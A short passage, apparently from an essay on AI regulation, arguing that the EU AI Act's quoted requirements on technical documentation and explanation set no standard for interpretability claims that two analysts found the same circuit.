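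The EU's AI Act is binding law, but its wording is general. In the passages Mahale quotes, the Act requires technical documentation to describe "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms" and gives people affected by certain automated decisions a right to a clear explanation of the system's role. Neither passage mentions circuits or sets a standard for how closely two analysts' accounts must agree. A provider that relied on a same-circuit claim would have to set and defend that standard itself.
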